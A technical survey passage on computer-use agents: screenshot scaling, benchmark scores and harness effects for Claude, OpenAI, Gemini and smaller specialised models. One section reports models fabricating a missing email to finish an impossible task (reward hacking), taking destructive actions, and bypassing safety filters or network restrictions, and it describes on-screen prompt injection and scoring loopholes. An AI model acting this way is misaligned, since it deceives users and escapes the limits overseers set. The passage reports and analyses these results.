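scale = the smallest of 1, 1568 ÷ longer side, and √(1,150,000 ÷ (width × height))

A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels gives scale factors of 1, 0.817 and 0.745. The harness uses the smallest and sends an image of 1,429 by 804. The "Do not track" switch, at (1440, 270) on the screen, appears in this image at about (1072, 201). Claude returns that position, and the harness divides both coordinates by 0.745 before clicking. If the developer forgets the division, the click lands 368 pixels too far left and 69 too high. Anthropic's table of click problems lists a consistent offset like this first.

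Opus 4.7 and later models accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens, where:

tokens = (width ÷ 28, rounded up) × (height ÷ 28, rounded up)

The 1,920 by 1,080 screen now needs no shrinking and takes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. A 4K screen (3,840 by 2,160) shrinks to 2,576 by 1,449 and takes 92 × 52 = 4,784 tokens, exactly the limit. A calendar day 24 pixels wide on that screen shrinks to 16. But more pixels don't always help in practice. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends starting with 1,280 by 720 for most uses and 1,920 by 1,080 for Opus 4.7.

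When text is too small to read, Claude can zoom in by specifying a rectangle on the screen, which the harness returns at full resolution. Later clicks still use the coordinates of the whole screenshot. Claude processes the extra detail only in the areas it requests, whereas CogAgent processed a high-resolution copy of every screen.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes results on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test, that give some idea of how much zooming helps. The two models are releases of one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, is for vetted partners. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with the earlier Mythos Preview on the test, with and without Python and an image-cropping tool.

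| Model | Longest side allowed | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 1,568 pixels | 79.3% | 93.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 2,576 pixels | 87.3% | 90.7% |

The tools added 13.7 points for the model with smaller images and 3.4 for the model with larger ones, as we would expect if cropping and higher resolution supply the same missing detail. Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor when both could crop, so its lead without tools may come more from the larger images than from better aim.

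Claude can also request several actions in one turn, such as clicking a search box, typing "do not track" and taking a screenshot. The harness carries them out in order. If one fails, it skips the rest and reports which actions it ran. This saves calls to the model, but Claude doesn't see the screen between actions. If a click misses the search box, the harness still records a success because the mouse did click, and it then types the text wherever the keyboard focus is. Claude can discover this only from the next screenshot. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes assumes that an action worked without checking, and developers can reduce this by telling it to take a screenshot and assess the result after every step.

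As with Qwen-CUA, old screenshots must eventually be removed, and removing them in blocks is cheaper for the same reason. Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and removing the others every 25 turns. With one screenshot per turn, the number visible to the model rises from 3 to 28 before each removal. This advice no longer suits the newest models, including Opus 5.5, because deleting an old screenshot from the history makes them lose all the reasoning they have written since. Anthropic offers to clear old screenshots on its own servers instead.

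The documentation also reports some results from Anthropic's internal tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicks more precisely than the larger Opus 4.6, which is further evidence that clicking and planning are separate skills. For both models, the highest reasoning setting costs more without improving accuracy on screen tasks. The lowest setting uses fewer tokens than turning reasoning off, because the model makes fewer mistakes that it has to retry.

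### From 35.6 to 86.0 per cent

The official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard lists results for several generations of Claude on the same tasks. These runs allowed 100 steps and used no framework.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of the previous row's failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 25% |
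| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 16% |

The largest jump, of 21.5 points or about 78 tasks, came between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 then matched the human score on the original OSWorld. The last two rows are harder to read as progress over time, because Opus and Fable are different product lines from Sonnet, and Fable 5 came out before Opus 5. The scores of Fable 5 and Opus 5 differ by about nine tasks.

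Raising the step limit from 50 to 100 didn't help the older models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.8 per cent with 50 steps and 35.6 per cent with 100, and Sonnet 4 didn't improve either. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher with the longer limit. It may have become better at recovering from mistakes, so that it could use the extra steps to try another route, or it may have become able to do tasks that need more than 50 steps. The total scores fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require comparing individual runs.

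As another example of persistence, Anthropic reported in its announcement of Fable 5 that the model finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, with a minimal harness. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even when the harness gave them additional tools. A demonstration chosen by the company is weaker evidence than a benchmark, but this one fits the general trend of the strongest models needing less help from frameworks.

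Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls that model the company's strongest at computer use, although it trails Fable 5 in the table above. The claim is based on OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of long workflows, where Opus 5 scored 70.57 per cent with up to 500 steps. Anthropic describes this figure as a success rate, but it almost certainly includes partial credit, since Opus 4.8 completed only 20.3 per cent of those workflows in full. Opus 5 may be slightly worse than Fable 5 on short tasks and better on long ones, or the difference on short tasks may be chance.

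The official runs in the table go up to August 2026. Anthropic's documentation for the computer use tool also covers newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but gives no benchmark scores for them.

### A better harness for the same model

Anthropic also runs OSWorld-Verified itself, and it revised its test harness in spring 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports averages over five runs of 361 tasks, with 100 steps and the highest reasoning setting. The revised harness fixed a bug in the zoom tool that affected turns with several actions. It also raised the model's output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

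Anthropic then repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which it had already released to a small group of partners. The unchanged model scored higher, and Anthropic concluded that it had been underreporting the model's performance. The text of the June card doesn't give the size of the increase. The scores below come from R&D World (2026), except the one for Opus 4.7, which comes from the website Agentpedia and probably also reflects the revised harness.

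| Model | OSWorld-Verified, Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 82.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 85.4% |

All of these models score within 2.6 points of each other, or about nine tasks. Mythos Preview is ahead of its successor, Mythos 5, by less than two tasks. Comparing the old score for Mythos Preview with the new one for Mythos 5 could easily have suggested an improvement, but all of it would have come from the harness.

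Anthropic made both changes together, so their separate effects are unclear. A model that reaches the token limit while still reasoning may be cut off before it chooses an action, but the old limit probably mattered on only a few tasks. Opus 4.8 averaged about 21,800 tokens per task at a high reasoning setting, so single turns of more than 16,000 must have been unusual. Those turns were probably most common on the hardest tasks, which decide the ranking when scores are above 80 per cent.

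Anthropic fixed a similar problem with ScreenSpot-Pro. Its prompts had given each image's dimensions after padding (the blank border that software adds to bring an image to a standard size). In a small number of cases, Mythos 5 also found the same image on its file system at a different size, and the mismatch confused it. Anthropic changed the prompt to give the unpadded size and re-tested its earlier models, so the comparison between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 is fair in this respect.

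The same problem partly affects the official leaderboard. Its maintainers may run agent code supplied by the developer. Sonnet 4.6 was run in March 2026, before Anthropic's revision, and Fable 5 was run after it, so some of the 13.9-point difference between them could be due to the harness. However, Fable 5's official score of 86.0 per cent in one run is close to Anthropic's own average of 85.0 per cent over five runs.

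### When the task can't be done as asked

An agent that keeps trying to fulfil an impossible request can do harm. Anthropic tests for this with ordinary computer tasks in which it has blocked the intended solution. In the June card's example, the user asks Claude to forward an email that doesn't exist. Claude should report the problem, but an "overeager" model works around it, for instance by writing the missing email and sending it. Anthropic varies the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so that some versions encourage such workarounds and others discourage them.

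Mythos 5 was slightly more likely to do this than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8, whichever prompt it had. Telling the model not to improvise still reduced the rate, so developers have some control over it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was also more likely to take destructive or overeager actions outside computer use. In May, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 across its tests as a whole, so models have not become steadily more careful as they have become more capable.

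OSWorld hardly measures this kind of restraint. An agent could invent solutions to all of its impossible tasks and still score above 90 per cent, because there are so few of them. Training that checks only the final state could even reward inventing solutions. If the check looked for a forwarded message in the "Sent" folder, an invented email might pass, a loophole similar to the one in CUA-Gym. Anthropic calls the behaviour in its test "reward hacking", which means earning a reward without doing what the designer intended, but it hasn't published enough about its computer-use training to show whether such rewards caused it.

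A model might also invent the email because it has misunderstood the request. Anthropic investigated this possibility for reckless and destructive actions in general. Its analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicated that the model represented such actions as violations while carrying them out. If the same is true of the email, clearer prohibitions would help more than clearer task descriptions, which fits the effect of the system prompts.

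The July card for Opus 5 has no separate section on the email test, but it reports on Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model, most of which may not involve a screen. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses monitored, Opus 5 tried to get around a safety filter or network restriction or, more rarely, to enter a service without permission. Anthropic found that the model did so to finish the user's task, not for any purpose of its own. Even this low rate can add up to many incidents in a widely used product, and automatic monitoring can miss some.

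Instructions planted on the screen are the other main source of harmful actions. Opus 4.8 resisted them somewhat less well than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's other safeguards closed the gap. Opus 5 made some of its largest safety gains in resisting these instructions. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that scan each screenshot for planted instructions. When they flag one, they steer Claude to check whether it came from the user. Anthropic turns the classifiers on by default for customers of the computer use tool. If the Qwen team tested Opus 4.8 with them on, the classifiers may partly explain its very low attack rate on RedTeamCUA.

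Anthropic still warns that Claude will sometimes obey text on a web page over the user's instructions. It advises developers to limit which websites Claude can reach. Like Qwen-CUA's developers, it also recommends precautions such as an isolated computer and human approval of consequential steps. Because Claude can now request several actions at once, the harness has to ask for that approval before each action, not just once per turn. Otherwise, Claude could fill in a payment form and submit it before anyone has checked it.

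## OpenAI's and Google's computer-use models

OpenAI and Google each began with a separate model for computer use and later built this ability into their general models, whereas Anthropic put it into its main model from the start. OpenAI and Google keep their models' parameters private, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' launch posts and documentation.

### Computer-Using Agent and Operator

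On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. The model received screenshots and produced mouse and keyboard actions, so it did not need access to a page's code.

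OpenAI compared its computer-use model with earlier agents that worked through the screen and with agents built only for the web. One of the tests, WebVoyager, consists of tasks on live sites such as Amazon and GitHub.

| Benchmark | Computer-Using Agent | Best earlier screen agent | Best earlier web agent | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
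| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

The model clearly beat the earlier screen agents, but on websites it roughly matched the web agents. Its one-point lead on WebArena is doubtful because OpenAI gave it written tips for each site. The prompts in OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) include the location of a shop's sales reports and a warning that one control looks like a drop-down menu but works differently. Such tips could account for the lead, since tutorials raised a small planner's score by more than 11 points in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

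OpenAI also ran a few everyday tasks ten times each. The agent succeeded every time at entering a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist, but only three times at finding a suitable house on the property site Redfin. It succeeded four times at formatting text in an unfamiliar web editor. When searching for a London concert hall, it succeeded three times with the original prompt and eight times with a more precise one that also mentioned the site's filters. Ten attempts are too few for a firm estimate, but the results suggest that the agent often failed because it didn't know how to use a site.

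OpenAI trained the model to ask the user before it placed an order or sent an email, and to decline banking transactions. On email sites, the user had to watch it work. A second model monitored the screen and paused the agent if it detected suspicious content.

### Two OSWorld scores

In July 2025 XLANG Lab ran OpenAI's model on OSWorld-Verified. It completed 31.3 per cent of tasks with 50 steps and averaged 30.5 per cent over two runs with 100, according to Yutori's copy of the official results. The better of these is 6.8 points below OpenAI's launch score, a difference of about 25 tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because almost everything about the test had changed:

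| | OpenAI's launch test | Official re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
| Step budget | 200 | 50 or 100 |
| Model | Launch version | API version, computer-use-preview |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | XLANG Lab's own |
| Computers | Virtual machines in VMware, with the dock moved | Amazon's cloud |

Neither the step budget nor the repaired tasks is likely to explain the difference. OpenAI found that its model scored higher with more steps, but in the re-run, doubling the budget from 50 to 100 brought no gain, so another doubling would probably have added little. In its repairs, XLANG Lab mostly corrected the checkers and left the tasks alone, and the first UI-TARS scored slightly higher on the repaired edition than in its own paper.

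That leaves the model version and the harness. In its launch prompt, OpenAI gave the agent the computer's password, advised it to copy and paste long text instead of retyping it, and told it how to declare a task impossible. The prompt also said that nobody was watching and that the agent should not ask for confirmation. The model had been trained to ask, and an agent that stops for confirmation before sending an email fails the task if nobody answers. OpenAI also moved the dock, the strip of program icons, from the left of the screen to the right because the model did slightly better that way.

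XLANG Lab had to write its own version of the agent because OpenAI had not published the one it used. The lab drew on OpenAI's code samples and an earlier project of its own, and adjusted the agents in preliminary runs. Its code is public, so anyone can inspect the prompt. Repeating the test is harder because OpenAI now marks the only listed snapshot of *computer-use-preview*, from March 2025, as deprecated.

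### Into the general models

By the time of the re-run, OpenAI had replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, trained with extra safety data on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Developers who used the API still got the GPT-4o version. The official scores are therefore weak evidence of how well Operator performed at the time.

ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a model in the same family as o3 that combines Operator's browser with deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing long reports from web sources. It also has a terminal and access to services such as Google Drive. The developers say in Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that these tools share one virtual computer. The agent can therefore find a file in the browser and process it in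 the terminal, and UI-TARS-2 could do the same two months later.

This was an old ambition at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Casey Chu, one of the developers, said in an interview that the computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2", after a 2017 paper in which OpenAI researchers trained agents on web tasks and found that they performed far worse than people.

OpenAI made computer use part of its main model with GPT-5.4 in 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, just above the human result on the original benchmark, and 92.8 per cent on Online-Mind2Web from screenshots alone. The news site gentic.news lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, the figure the Qwen team also used in its comparison. Neither OSWorld-Verified score can be checked against the official leaderboard, because as of August 2026 the only OpenAI models it listed without a framework were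 computer-use-preview and o3.

OpenAI's newer results come from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long workflows. Its tasks average about 27 checkpoints, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. A dash marks a setting that OpenAI's launch post doesn't give.

| Model | Release and score type | Score | Harness | Step budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June release, partial | 46.7% | Several actions per turn | 150 |
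| GPT-5.5 | June release, binary | About 13% | Benchmark developers' | 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August release, offline tasks, partial | 65.7% | OpenAI's | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline tasks, partial | 72.6% | OpenAI's | – |

The first row comes from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the second from the benchmark's own paper, *OSWorld2.0*, and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't measure progress between the models, because the later test used a newer release of the benchmark and left out every task that needs the internet. OpenAI gives only partial scores for its two newer models, so readers can't tell how many workflows either one finished. For GPT-5.5, the partial score was more than three times the binary one.

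GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are easier to compare with each other. On ScreenSpot-Pro, without tools, Astra hit 92.7 per cent of targets and Sol hit 76.9 per cent, so Astra missed about two thirds fewer. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra's shortfall from full marks was only a fifth smaller than Sol's. As with GTA1's larger clicking module, a big improvement in clicking accuracy brought a much smaller improvement in task results, which suggests that most of Sol's failures on tasks had causes other than inaccurate clicks.

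OpenAI promoted Astra largely on its ability to use a person's computer, and Forlini (2026) put that ability in the headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. The gain in speed may matter more to users than the gain in score. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra needed about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with about 75 for Sol, though 40 minutes is still a long time to leave an agent unsupervised with access to someone's accounts.

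OpenAI therefore also tested how often the models did something harmful or unauthorised on computer tasks chosen to provoke it. Sol did so in 22.0 per cent of cases and Astra in 2.4 per cent. Anthropic's models fell in between, from 9.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 18.3 per cent for Fable 5. All of them ran in a simple harness without the confirmations that OpenAI's products normally require. When OpenAI added Auto-review, a safeguard that can block an action, Sol's rate fell to 4.3 per cent and Astra's to 1.8 per cent, so the rates without these protections exaggerate the difference that users would notice. If OpenAI picked tasks on which its own earlier models had misbehaved, the test would also make Sol look worse than a neutral set would.

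OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use from these still newer models, and better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. GPT-6 Astra's scores don't apply to them.

### Several actions per turn

Recent GPT models, like recent Claude models, can request several actions in one reply. This helps most when the model can predict what the screen will look like after each action. An agent can fill in several fields of a form in one reply because all the fields are visible at once. But on the way to the "Do Not Track" switch, each click opens a menu or page that the agent hasn't seen, so it needs a new screenshot almost every time.

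Suppose a form has eight text fields. Filling it in takes eight clicks, eight rounds of typing and a final click on "Submit", or 17 actions. With one action per turn, the agent needs 17 turns. With batching, it can fill in the whole form in one turn, check the new screenshot and submit in the next. If each turn adds one screenshot and the model receives all the earlier ones again, the number of screenshots it processes is:

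One action per turn: 1 + 2 + … + 17 = 153

Batched: 1 + 2 = 3

At 2,000 tokens per screenshot, that is 306,000 input tokens against 6,000. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, the screenshots would cost $3.06 against $0.06. The actual gap is smaller, because OpenAI charges separate rates for input it has stored from earlier turns, and a harness can remove old screenshots. The output shrinks less than the input because the model still has to write all 17 actions, though it no longer writes a new thought before each one.

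If a step limit counts turns, an agent that batches eight actions per turn can also do far more within 150 steps than one that sends a single action per turn. In the Qwen team's comparison on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 averaged 84 turns per task and Qwen-CUA averaged 219. A limit of 150 would have cut off many of Qwen-CUA's attempts but probably few of GPT-5.5's. Turn counts alone don't show which agent worked more efficiently, because a turn with one click counts the same as a turn that completes a form.

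### Gemini: from the browser to the desktop

Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025 as a separate model, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and optimised mainly for web browsers. According to 9to5Google, the company said the model was "not yet optimized for desktop OS-level control", and Google's launch results covered only websites and phones.

According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, the model receives the user's request, a screenshot and a list of recent actions, and returns a function call, a structured command that the developer's software carries out. The functions include clicking, typing and browser commands, such as one that opens the browser. OpenAI's first model had no such browser commands. In its web tests, it had to click the address bar and the back button, which took extra steps and gave it more chances to miss.

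For AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark, Google had to remove the browser commands and rewrite the model's instructions to suit a phone. A developer who uses the standard interface might therefore not get the same performance.

The web results show how much a score can depend on who runs the test. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* combines figures from other companies' announcements with results from tests run by Google and by Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents. In the WebVoyager figures below, the Browserbase results and Google's own figure come from AI News Today.

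| Model | Developer's own figure | Browserbase's run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 88.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 87.0% | 61.0% |

The two models were almost level in the developers' own figures, but Gemini led by 19 points in Browserbase's runs. Browserbase's comparison is fairer because, according to Google, every model received the same tasks on the same websites on the same day, and people judged the results. OpenAI had tested its model nine months earlier, removed 35 tasks that no longer worked and used GPT-4o as the judge.

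OpenAI's 26-point drop probably has several causes. Websites had changed in the meantime, and some may have begun to block automated visitors. GPT-4o may have passed attempts that a person would have failed. Browserbase's harness may also have suited OpenAI's model less well than OpenAI's own. Gemini's score fell too, by 9 points, so Browserbase's conditions were probably harder for all the models, but that leaves much of OpenAI's drop unexplained.

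Google then followed OpenAI in giving up the separate computer-use model. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026), published on 24 June 2026, announced a computer-use tool built into a general model. Cua, which makes tools for such agents, had early access and tested the model on demanding desktop software, including KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost most of its points on tasks that required creating a design from scratch, because it failed to finish them within 200 steps. After the second screenshot, it also sometimes described things not on the screen. The benchmark is hard for every model, and the best agent Cua has tested completed only 6 of the 25 expert KiCad tasks.

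Gemini had caught up considerably on more ordinary desktop tasks. gentic.news' *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists that model at 76.2 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, without naming the harness or the step budget. The official leaderboard has no result for a Gemini model alone, but it lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.3 per cent with 100 steps inside OpenAPA, a framework from Laiye that can also run code. If both figures are right, the framework and the ability to run code together added only about two points, though the two tests may differ in too many ways for so small a gap to mean much.

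Google released three versions of Gemini 4 in the autumn of 2026. Argon came first, on 13 October, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced it as the company's latest frontier model. Carbon followed on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and the cheaper Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). According to Google's developer documentation, *Computer use*, Gemini 4 and the 3.x models can control browsers, phones and desktops. The documentation describes what the interface allows, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores can't replace a test of Gemini 4.

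Each action from these newer models comes with an "intent", a short explanation of why the model chose it. A harness can show the intent to the user, for example before a purchase, or store it for later checks. The intent helps people spot misunderstandings but, like the thoughts in UI-TARS's training data, it may not be the real reason for the action.

### What outsiders can learn about the training

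The *Operator System Card* is OpenAI's oldest and fullest account of how it trained a computer-use model. It describes two stages. Supervised learning on specialised data taught the model to read the screen and control the mouse and keyboard, and reinforcement learning then built on those skills. UI-TARS-2 and Qwen-CUA were trained in the same broad order. The card gives more detail than Anthropic disclosed about its first computer-use model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions only "targeted training for professional environments" alongside its general work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

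The published recipes include details that OpenAI and Google have left out. Wang and colleagues released CUA-Gym's tasks together with the programs that score them, so outsiders could find the loophole in the spreadsheet task. OpenAI's and Google's scoring programs may have similar flaws, but outsiders cannot look for them. Outsiders also cannot check whether the training tasks resembled those in OSWorld or WebVoyager, which both companies could read before they trained their models.

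It is also unclear how much the companies relied on recordings of people at work. XLANG Lab assessed the importance of such recordings in 2025, but it based its conclusion on UI-TARS and OpenCUA, the strongest models with public technical details at the time, so the conclusion may not apply to OpenAI's or Google's models. OpenAI's "specialised data" could mean human recordings, labelled screenshots, output from other models or all three.

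OpenAI explained the failures in the web editor by saying that the model struggles with interfaces it "hasn't interacted much with during training". This implies that its first model was trained by interacting with particular programs, and that the skill carried over only partly to others. Outsiders can look for the same pattern in newer models by testing them on software too new or too obscure to have been in their training. Such tests can show where a model is weak, but not whether more demonstrations, more practice or a better base model would fix the weakness.

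## Small models trained for computer use in 2026

OpenAI and Google have replaced their separate computer-use models with general ones, but several developers still train models of around 30 billion parameters mainly to operate computers. These models include GUI-Owl-1.5 from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, Holo3 from H Company, UI-Mate from Tencent, and Navigator n2 from Yutori. The official scores below come from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. The other two scores come from the developers' own reports, *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) and *Navigator n2* (Yutori, 2026).

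| Model | Parameters | OSWorld-Verified | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5 32B | 32 billion | 55.4% | Official, one run, 50 steps |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion active | 80.4% | Official, two runs, 100 steps |
| UI-Mate-27B | 27 billion | 77.0% | Developer's own |
| Navigator n2 | 27 billion | 85.3% | Developer's own |

GUI-Owl-1.5 scored 55.4 per cent in its official run without using code or an accessibility tree. Six months earlier, a GUI-Owl model of the same size had scored 38.9 per cent inside a framework, which the new model did not need. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 58.1 per cent with the same 50 steps in October 2025. The other three models are stronger evidence for specialisation.

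### Holo3

H Company built Holo3 35B A3B from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The model's page, *Holo3 35B A3B*, lists open datasets, synthetic trajectories and human-annotated examples as training data. The company also used reinforcement learning. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) describes invented business websites on which the model did some of its practice. Coding agents wrote each site from a scenario, along with tasks and scripts to check the results, much as in CUA-Gym.

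Holo3's official score of 80.4 per cent is higher than H Company's own figure of 77.8. The two official runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so chance could explain the 2.6-point difference. No other entry on the leaderboard, including frameworks, scored higher at the time. Kimi K2.6, a general model with about a trillion parameters, scored 73.1 per cent. In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became the first general model to beat Holo3 without a framework or code actions, scoring 0.3 points higher.

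CUA-Gym apparently used the same Qwen model and raised its score from 54.5 to 62.1 per cent, so H Company's training added far more. The reason is unclear because H Company does not disclose how much data it used or its training settings.

Holo3 was less reliable outside the conditions it was trained for. H Company's *Holo3.1* (2026), which introduces an updated version, acknowledges that "strong performance in one setting does not necessarily transfer to another" and gives phones and unfamiliar harnesses as examples. The update raised the AndroidWorld score from 67 to 79.3 per cent. It also lets the model return actions as function calls, whereas Holo3 could only write them in a structured text format.

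### UI-Mate: checking the data

Tencent trained UI-Mate in two sizes, from Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B. The model receives screenshots and can return several mouse and keyboard actions in one turn. Its tasks come from public datasets such as OpenCUA's AgentNet, from steps where earlier agents failed, from real documents, and from lists of what each program can do.

Before an attempt, a language model writes code that sets up the computer and its files. It uses real documents where possible instead of inventing them. Real office files were about six times as large as synthetic ones, and attempts at tasks with real files took an average of 58.4 steps, compared with 38.5 for synthetic files. A spreadsheet with merged headings and irrelevant columns makes even a simple instruction harder to carry out.

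A multimodal judge then checks each trajectory. It first rejects tasks that are ambiguous, impossible or already complete at the start. Then it splits the instruction into separate required results and looks for evidence of each in the screenshots and actions. For example, if the agent must enter an amount in an expense form and email the form to a manager, the judge must find the step where the agent entered the right amount as well as the final "Message sent" screenshot. Tencent keeps the trajectory for supervised fine-tuning only if every result has evidence.

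For reinforcement learning, Tencent adopted CUA-Gym's rule that a scoring program must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a finished one, but when a language model audited programs that had passed, about 18 per cent didn't match their instructions. Many were too strict about the form of an answer, and others contained checks that proved nothing. The team now also tests each program on a plausible but wrong result, which it should reject, and on a different correct result, which it should accept. Testing a wrong result could have caught the loophole in CUA-Gym's spreadsheet task.

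### UI-Mate: learning from long attempts

As in Qwen-CUA's training, the model attempts a task several times and learns from the differences in reward. Failed attempts tend to last longer, because the agent keeps trying things. If every turn gets the same credit as the whole attempt, failures therefore have more influence on the update than successes. To correct this, UI-Mate weights the average reward μ by the number of turns T in each attempt:

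μ = (T₁R₁ + T₂R₂ + … + TₙRₙ) ÷ (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

Each turn of attempt i then gets the advantage Rᵢ − μ. If one attempt succeeds in 10 turns and another fails in 30, the ordinary average is 0.5, so the success contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the failure 30 × −0.5 = −15. The weighted average is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, and the contributions become 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 and 30 × −0.25 = −7.5, which balance.

An optional teacher model can also mark the steps that made progress or caused a failure, and shift credit towards them. With the teacher and a sampler that favours applications the model handles poorly, training often reached a similar level of performance in fewer than half as many updates. Neither consistently raised the final score, and the team concludes that data coverage and quality are the main limits.

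Keeping the model's earlier thoughts in its input raised UI-Mate's score by 2 to 3 points, whereas OpenCUA and Nguyen and colleagues had found almost no benefit. Task length may explain the difference, because training UI-Mate with earlier thoughts helped on long tasks across several applications but hardly at all on short ones. During reinforcement learning, however, the earlier thoughts made the model settle on one approach too early, and it finished with a lower score.

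### Demonstrations in the prompt

A user can record a task once to show UI-Mate details that a short request often leaves out, such as which template an office uses or how it names its files. A vision-language model describes each recorded action and divides the recording into subtasks, each with a goal and a visible sign that it is complete. The resulting workflow contains no click positions, so the agent has to find every target on the current screen. The harness gives the agent a checklist of all the subtasks, with details only for the current one. When the agent sees that a subtask is complete, it reports this and receives details for the next one.

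To discourage blind copying, Tencent included training examples in which the workflow was partly wrong or irrelevant. It also left out minor actions, such as scrolling or closing a pop-up, so the model had to work them out from the screenshot.

| Test | Without demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 33 office workflows, fully correct | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| The same workflows, partial credit | 67.9% | 81.1% |
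| 30 OSWorld tasks | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| 10 very long tasks, mostly building games | 76.8% | 81.2% |

In one game task, the agent had to set which bullet a character fires. Without the demonstration, it changed one copy of the character in a single level, which looks almost the same on screen as changing the reusable template. With the demonstration, it changed the template.

These gains come from demonstrations of the same task the agent then had to do, so they don't show that it can adapt a procedure to a new case. Tencent has 45 human recordings of related tasks but has tried only ten of them, and the gains were too unstable to report as a main result. Tencent also chose the 30 OSWorld tasks because UI-Mate had failed them and a stronger agent had solved them, so the average gain across all of OSWorld would be smaller.

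Large models can use demonstrations too, and Kimi K2.6 also improved on the game tasks. Small models may benefit more, since Nguyen and colleagues found that written tutorials helped the smallest planner they tested far more than they helped a stronger one.

### Navigator n2

Yutori doesn't name the base model of Navigator n2. It trained n2 with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and generated over 10,000 tasks in two months. Agents explored each program to find out what it could do, then attempted the tasks to expose faulty checks. Once the model solves a task reliably, Yutori moves the task into the supervised data and uses harder ones for reinforcement learning.

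The company is also experimenting with self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. In the company's tests, self-distillation reached peak performance four times faster than learning from groups of attempts. It also worked well on tasks that the model never solved, from which a model learns nothing under Qwen-CUA's method.

n2 can use the screen, a command line, other tools and code, and Yutori trained it to choose between them, which Qwen-CUA's developers apparently had not done.

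On OSWorld 2.0, n2 scored 65.2 per cent for partial completion at an average cost of $1.46 a task, according to Yutori's own leaderboard. It had a limit of 500 steps and could take several actions per step. Yutori gives no binary score and doesn't say which release of the benchmark it used, though the release could affect the ranking. Yutori lists GPT-5.6 Sol below n2, at 62.7 per cent, but OpenAI reports 65.7 per cent for Sol on the offline tasks of the August release.

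n2's score also depends on long attempts. With 150 steps it scored 45.5 per cent, just below GPT-5.5's 46.7. Increasing the number of steps to 500 added almost 20 points to n2's score and fewer than three to GPT-5.5's.

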